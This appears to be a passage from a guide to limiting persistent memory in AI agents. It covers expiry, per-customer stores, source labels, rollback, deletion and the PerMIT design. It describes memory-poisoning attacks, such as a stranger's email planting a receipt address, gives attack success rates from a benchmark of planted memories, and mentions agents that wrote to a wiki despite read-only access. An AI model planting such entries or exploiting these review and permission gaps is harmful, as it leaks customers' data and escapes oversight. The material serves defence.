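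In step 6, the reviewer shouldn't count the whole transcript as evidence for an entry. The transcript also contains the stranger's email about receipts, so the false preference would appear to have support. Only the customer's own messages, or a record that the shop trusts, can confirm an entry.

The reviewer should also expect many false alarms. About 9% of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues checked had weak or no support, so a store of 200 entries could contain about 18 doubtful ones even if nobody had attacked it. It makes sense to start with the doubtful entries that name an account or an address, or that give the assistant permission to do something.

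For the agent that fixes one bug a day and has no notes file, the first four steps might give this result:

| Place | Can Monday's agent write to it? | Can Tuesday's agent read it? | Who else can write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes | No, the harness deletes it | Nobody |
| Company's code | Yes | Yes | The company's programmers |
| Comments on bug reports | Yes | Yes | Anyone who can report a bug |
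| Test logs | Yes, by running tests | Yes, if the harness keeps them | Other programs that run tests |
| Temporary files on a shared machine | Yes | Yes, unless something clears them | Other agents on that machine |
| Instruction file | No | Yes | The developers |

The agent has no memory feature, and the harness deletes its transcript every evening, but up to four places still link Monday's run to Tuesday's. The link through the code is unavoidable because the agent's job is to change the code, but programmers can review each change. The comments are riskier because outsiders can write there, possibly without review. The temporary files are the easiest to overlook. If the company tests the agent on a new machine every time, their folder is empty during the test, and the link exists only on the machine where the agent does its real work.

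## Setting limits again: expiry, scope, deletion and rollback

The inventory lists the links between one run and the next. For each link, the operator has to decide whether to cut it, narrow it, or keep it and monitor it.

Operators can choose from eight measures, listed below roughly from strongest to weakest. The strongest remove a link, while the weakest only help people notice or undo the damage.

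### Keeping nothing

An operator can fully restore episodic boundedness by storing no state, provided the inventory has found no other link between tasks. The application deletes the transcript after each task and turns off the provider's storage, which OpenAI allows in each request. New and existing users then start with the same input, so a test on a fresh account is valid for everyone.

When an agent keeps no memory between runs, users have to repeat themselves and the agent repeats its mistakes. The operator also loses the evidence it would need to explain a bad answer. This measure usually fails because something was left in place, such as a log that a later run can read, or storage that a programmer turned on to investigate a fault and forgot to turn off.

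Temporary conversations do the same for one conversation at a time and leave memory on for the rest. A temporary conversation would have kept a request for recipes for a diabetic friend out of the user's memory, but only if the user had chosen it in advance. It also keeps content only out of later conversations, so the provider may still hold a copy.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long earlier work can influence later work. If entries last 30 days, a note from March can't affect a reply in June.

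Different memory entries need different expiry periods. A delivery instruction may be out of date in a week, while an allergy matters for years. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that people's habits and preferences change at different speeds, so a single rule for updating all of them will be wrong for some.

Copying can keep text past its expiry date. Suppose entries expire after 30 days, but a weekly clean-up merges them into a new summary with a new date. The text can then survive for years, although no entry is ever more than a week old. To prevent this, the summary should take the earliest expiry date among its sources. Some memory systems only lower an entry's ranking as it ages instead of expiring it, so the right query can still bring it back.

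Permissions need to expire even more than facts do, but time limits work poorly for fast software. An agent that makes one call per second can use an hour-long credential 3,600 times. Ding and colleagues describe one scheme that limits the number of operations instead of the time. Under another scheme, a helper agent loses its authority soon after the agent that started it stops running.

### Separate memory and read-only memory

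If the shop keeps a separate memory store for each customer, a customer's history carries over to their own later conversations but can't reach anyone else's. This limits how many people a bad entry can affect, but not how long it affects them.

They also stop the assistant from using what it learned from one customer to help another. If a kettle has a faulty switch, the assistant may have to work that out again in every store until an employee adds the fault to its shared instructions.

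Separating memory stores fails when the boundaries between them are wrong. Ding and colleagues observe that systems tend to set these boundaries at design time, with no procedure for changing them. If a couple shares an account and then splits up, one store holds facts about both people. A recall test can miss a leak between stores, because a correct fact from the wrong customer's store still counts as a correct answer.

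With read-only memory, a run can use the store but cannot leave anything in it for the next run. In that respect it is stricter than a private store that the agent can write to, but a mistake in a shared read-only store reaches everyone who uses it at once. Staff have to update the store, and an agent that finds an error can only report it. If staff copy its reports into the store without checking them, the agent can in effect write to it.

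A read-only setting may cover one tool while another tool can still write to the same folder. The OpenAI agents that left thousands of posts on a public wiki were also supposed to have read-only access.

### Source labels and human review

A source label records whether the customer typed an entry, the order system returned it, a stranger's email contained it, or the model inferred it.

Labels let the harness treat entries differently, though they don't reduce carry-over. For example, the harness could let an entry from an email inform a reply but not set the address for a receipt. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* similarly recommends that old, poorly sourced or out-of-context entries not influence high-impact actions without verification.

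These measures mostly require engineering work and some extra questions to the user. Labels fail if the model drops them when it summarises, or assigns them itself after reading an attacker's text. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source did worse than an empty memory. Saving the source first solved the problem.

Human review of writes is slow. If the shop's assistant saves 400 entries a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the review takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If the shop allows only an hour, each entry gets nine seconds. The shop could instead review only the entries that can affect an action, which would take ten minutes if those make up 5% of the total.

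*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review by someone who lacks the practical capacity to judge independently, for example because they have too little time, evidence or authority. Approval rates don't show whether this is happening, because a reviewer who approves almost everything may be seeing good entries or may not be reading them. A better check is to add some deliberately bad entries and count how many the reviewer catches.

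Even a careful reviewer will miss some harmful entries. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, notes that looked narrow led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones.

### Version history and rollback

A version history lets someone restore an earlier state of an agent's memory after finding a problem, but it doesn't stop earlier work from affecting later work. The history takes extra storage, and restoring an earlier state discards anything useful the agent has saved since.

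Suppose the shop discovers in June that a stranger's email in March added a second address for receipts to the assistant's memory. If the shop restores the version from before that email, it loses three months of good entries. It could instead remove the bad entry and everything derived from it, but only if it knows which entries those are. Either way, the stranger still has the receipts that the assistant already sent.

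Restoring an earlier state can also cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and crashes, and the harness restores it to a point before the payment. The agent then writes a new payment request with a slightly different description, and the bank pays twice. Ding and colleagues describe a way to prevent this by recording irreversible actions and replaying the recorded results instead of sending the requests again. For actions that allow it, the operator can add a compensating action, such as a refund.

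*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving these jobs to a separate layer of software. The model only proposes changes, and the layer validates each one before committing it, keeps an audit trail, and reverses or compensates for changes where necessary. The paper argues that stronger models may make fewer invalid proposals but will still need durable records and permission limits. It presents a conceptual framework that has not been peer reviewed, and it gives no evidence of how well such a layer works.

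### Six questions about each stored item

Most of these measures need information about individual entries. Ding and colleagues organise this information into six questions. They write a stored item as a record with eight fields:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩.

Here v is the content and τ is the time. The other six fields hold the answers to the questions in the table below, in the same order. Most memory systems represent only v explicitly.

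The table applies the questions to the false preference from the stranger's email.

| Question | What it asks | The entry "also send receipts to this address" |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (a) | Who or what permits the item to influence an action? | Only a stranger, though the entry looks like the customer's wish |
| Scope (c) | Which user, task, tool and period does it apply to? | The entry doesn't say, so the assistant might also use it for refund letters |
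| Mutability (m) | Can someone revise, replace or lock it, or does it fade? | The assistant can overwrite it but has no reason to |
| Provenance (p) | Which source, time and changes produced it? | The assistant didn't save the email it came from |
| Recoverability (r) | Can someone reverse what it caused? | Nobody can recall the receipts, and the shop can list them only if its logs link actions to entries |
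| Actionability (k) | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | The assistant saved it as a preference, but it works as permission to send data |

The more directly a stored item can lead to an action, the stronger its authority, provenance and recoverability need to be. A wrong favourite colour does little harm even if nobody knows where it came from, but a payment instruction without a source should not lead to a payment.

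### Five rules that a reset satisfies automatically

Ding and colleagues also give five rules that should hold whenever a system saves, changes or uses stored items:

1. Authority monotonicity: an item may influence an action only under a permission that is still valid. A permission can narrow over time but must never silently widen again.
2. Scope non-expansion: no operation may silently extend an item to more users, tasks or tools.
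3. Deletion propagation: deleting an item must also reach its summaries, search indexes, cached copies and anything else derived from it.
4. Provenance preservation: a summary may shorten an item, but it must keep enough of the item's origin for someone to verify and correct it later.
5. Rollback traceability: each action must point back to the items that justified it, so that if one turns out to be bad, someone can find every decision it affected.

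An agent that resets after each task satisfies all five rules automatically, because it keeps no items that could break them. If developers add a notes file, they have to enforce each rule themselves.

The fifth rule shows that a reset also has a drawback. A payment agent that deletes its transcripts keeps no old items that could turn out to be bad, but if it makes a wrong payment, nobody can find out why. An agent that takes consequential actions therefore needs a log that people can read but its later runs can't.

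### What research has concentrated on

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they cover, and a work could count towards several. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200, but auditing appears in only 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27. Authority is the least covered of the six questions, with 72 works.

The imbalance probably isn't due to how they searched, because most of their searches targeted work on governance, deletion and recovery, which raised the share of such work from about a sixth to about a third. They also had a second person independently label a sample of 236 works, with agreement scores of 0.82 on the operations and 0.74 on the six questions. They still call their counts estimates within one set of papers, not a census.

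The count of 27 is broad because it combines restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. The last is the most important and the rarest. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it takes.

One objection is that researchers neglect rollback because most stored state is disposable. If the assistant has saved the wrong favourite colour, the user can correct it. Ding and colleagues accept this for state with no serious consequences, and criticise the neglect only for state that is both lasting and consequential, such as credentials and records of open tasks.

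Their counts cover research, and products may be ahead of it in some respects, since Anthropic's memory stores already keep versions. They conclude from public documentation that users of deployed assistants can inspect or delete some memories and that organisations can limit what memory is available. The documentation rarely explains how to trace which entries came from others, or how to reverse an action that a memory influenced.

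### A pilot test of the rules

Ding and colleagues put several memory systems through nine scenarios to find out whether the rules can be tested. In one, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same detail again, a colleague proposes a conflicting value, and the user then asks for deletion.

Fifteen checks covered required duties, such as recording a deletion or blocking an action after someone has withdrawn permission. Another 41, scored separately, checked that nothing leaked, for example that a deleted value had not reappeared.

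| System | Duties performed (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that store the original text | 7 each | 40 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself, in one local setup | 3 | 36 |

A system with no memory passes every leak check because it has nothing to leak, so a single combined score would have rewarded forgetting.

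The systems that store text did well on questions whose answers were in the text, such as whether the user had deleted a value, but failed on questions that depended on records they didn't keep, such as which permissions were currently valid. Extracting facts made this worse because it discarded some of the structure. Replacing the model that read the memory with three others didn't help, though all four were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights.

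The pilot shows that a system can recall well and still fail to govern what it has stored. It doesn't show that deployed products fail, or that Mem0 is worse than its competitors. The reference program's perfect score shows only that the tasks are possible, since its developers wrote it to follow the rules. The pilot also didn't add the missing fields to a system that extracts facts and rerun the scenarios, which would have been the most informative comparison. Without it, it's unclear whether such systems just lack a few fields or have a deeper problem.

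### What PerMIT guarantees

PerMIT, the memory design by Jiang and colleagues, enforces part of the authority rule and comes with mathematical proofs. It trusts only text the user types and values someone has confirmed, so all tool output is untrusted.

The agent can't read untrusted text. A separate model without tools searches it and returns a handle, a label that stands for a value without revealing it. Suppose the agent needs to send a receipt to the address from the stranger's email. It puts the handle in the email tool's address field, and the software pauses and displays the exact address, its source and the user's original request. The software sends the email only if someone approves.

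Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved, character for character, for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same typed input, random choices and schedule but may have different untrusted text in memory:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is everything the confirmation step displays, along with the decisions, and Beh is everything the agent does. If the displays and decisions are the same, the agent behaves the same way, so hidden text can influence the agent only through what the approver sees.

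Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs step by step, has checked both guarantees for the core of the single-user version. The sharing features and part of the batch handling rely on ordinary written proofs. Both guarantees assume that the software labels sources correctly, that stored text doesn't change, and that the display shows the real value. The first also assumes that whoever approves a value intends it for that tool, which a tired user or a mistaken model may not. The proofs cover only the design, so a company could still build it incorrectly.

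The main gap in episodic boundedness is that approvals don't expire. Once a user approves an address for the email tool, the agent can use that tool to send it any message in any later task. The approval is persistent state that can authorise an action. Jiang and colleagues leave time-limited approvals to future work, so the proofs don't cover systems that add them.

They also tested the design on Trojan Hippo, the benchmark of dormant planted memories. With ordinary document search and no defence, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2.5 80% of the time and against GPT-5.4 20% of the time. With PerMIT and the agent's own model as approver, none succeeded against the four models tested. Even when the approver accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection in these tests came from hiding the text. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt their wording to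 the approver.

The effect on usefulness varied by model. GPT-5.4's average score on ordinary memory tasks fell from 99 without a defence to about 89 with a perfect approver, and to 83 when the model acted as its own approver. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 86 to 97 with a perfect approver, but PerMIT also searches memory differently, so the approval step may not be the cause.

A shared version of PerMIT counts approvals from different users. Once enough of them have approved an entry for a tool, others can use it with that tool without confirming it. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut each user's approvals by 38%. However, it weakens the separation between users, and the limits on risk depend on assumptions about how often honest reviewers catch bad entries.

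### Why deletion is hard

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant to delay a delivery because she is in hospital, and later asks it to forget her illness. The assistant deletes its note, but the illness may still be recorded in the stored conversation, a summary of her preferences, the search index, an employee's copy of the chat and the memory store's version history. If the summary says "needs deliveries after 10 am for health reasons", a search for "hospital" won't find it.

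Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which current memory systems scored 3% and 1% on two tasks that test whether changing or removing information also updates the entries that depend on it. They also cite a study in which supposedly forgotten information resurfaced in response to questions that referred to it indirectly or by another name.

One repair method withdraws everything derived from a deleted item, then restores only what it can validate again. The method needs a record of which entries came from which, and a system that has merged many notes into one unsourced summary no longer has that record. The shop may then have to delete the whole summary and rebuild it from the remaining conversations.

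Deletion also conflicts with some of the other measures. A version history that nobody can alter is strong evidence of what an agent knew, but nobody can erase an entry from it on request. As a compromise, the shop could log that an entry existed, who deleted it and when, but not its text. An auditor would then know that an entry had been deleted but couldn't read what the assistant had relied on.

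Customers can't easily check whether a deletion has worked. Searching the store can reveal a remaining copy, but it can't rule out copies elsewhere. For data removed from a trained model, Ding and colleagues cite a result that a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass a check that it was removed.

The provider's own copies, such as OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, follow separate rules and can outlast the shop's notes. A shop may therefore be unable to keep a promise of immediate and complete deletion. It should tell customers what it deletes itself, what its provider may retain and for how long.

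### Settings for three systems

How much a system should keep depends on what its next task needs. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends persistence that is "minimal, reviewable, and revocable" as the safest default. The table lists settings based on that advice for three systems.

| System | Recommended setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translation service | No stored state, provider storage off, and a read-only list of approved terms | One text rarely helps with the next, and the list provides the consistency that memory would |
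| Customer-support assistant | Separate store per customer, with source labels, expiry dates by type of entry, human review of entries that affect money or addresses, and version history | Customers benefit from continuity, but the assistant reads text from strangers and can issue refunds |
| Coding agent on a month-long project | One writable store for the project, with an end date, daily credentials, version history, and human review of changes to the code and notes | The whole month is one task, so the agent needs its notes until the project ends and no longer |

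For the translation service, the main drawback is that it can't learn a client's style. If a client objects to a word, an employee adds the preferred word to the list. A client with a long series of related documents could have its own list, still read-only to the model.

Setting limits for the support assistant takes the most judgement. Order history should stay in the order system, where the assistant can look it up, so memory only has to hold what that system doesn't record, such as a preferred delivery time. The shop could keep such preferences for a year and notes about a complaint for 90 days after settling it. The assistant should check refund approvals in the payment system each time instead of relying on its notes. The shop could also offer temporary conversations for sensitive questions.

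The coding agent can start fresh each morning from the notes and the automated test results. Its credentials should cover only this project, and its temporary folder should be empty at the start of each run. If the agent finds something useful to other projects, a programmer can check it and add it to the company's shared instructions.

At the end of the month, the company should revoke the credentials, cancel any scheduled runs and move the notes to an archive that agents can't read. If the project overruns, a person should set the new end date, not the agent.
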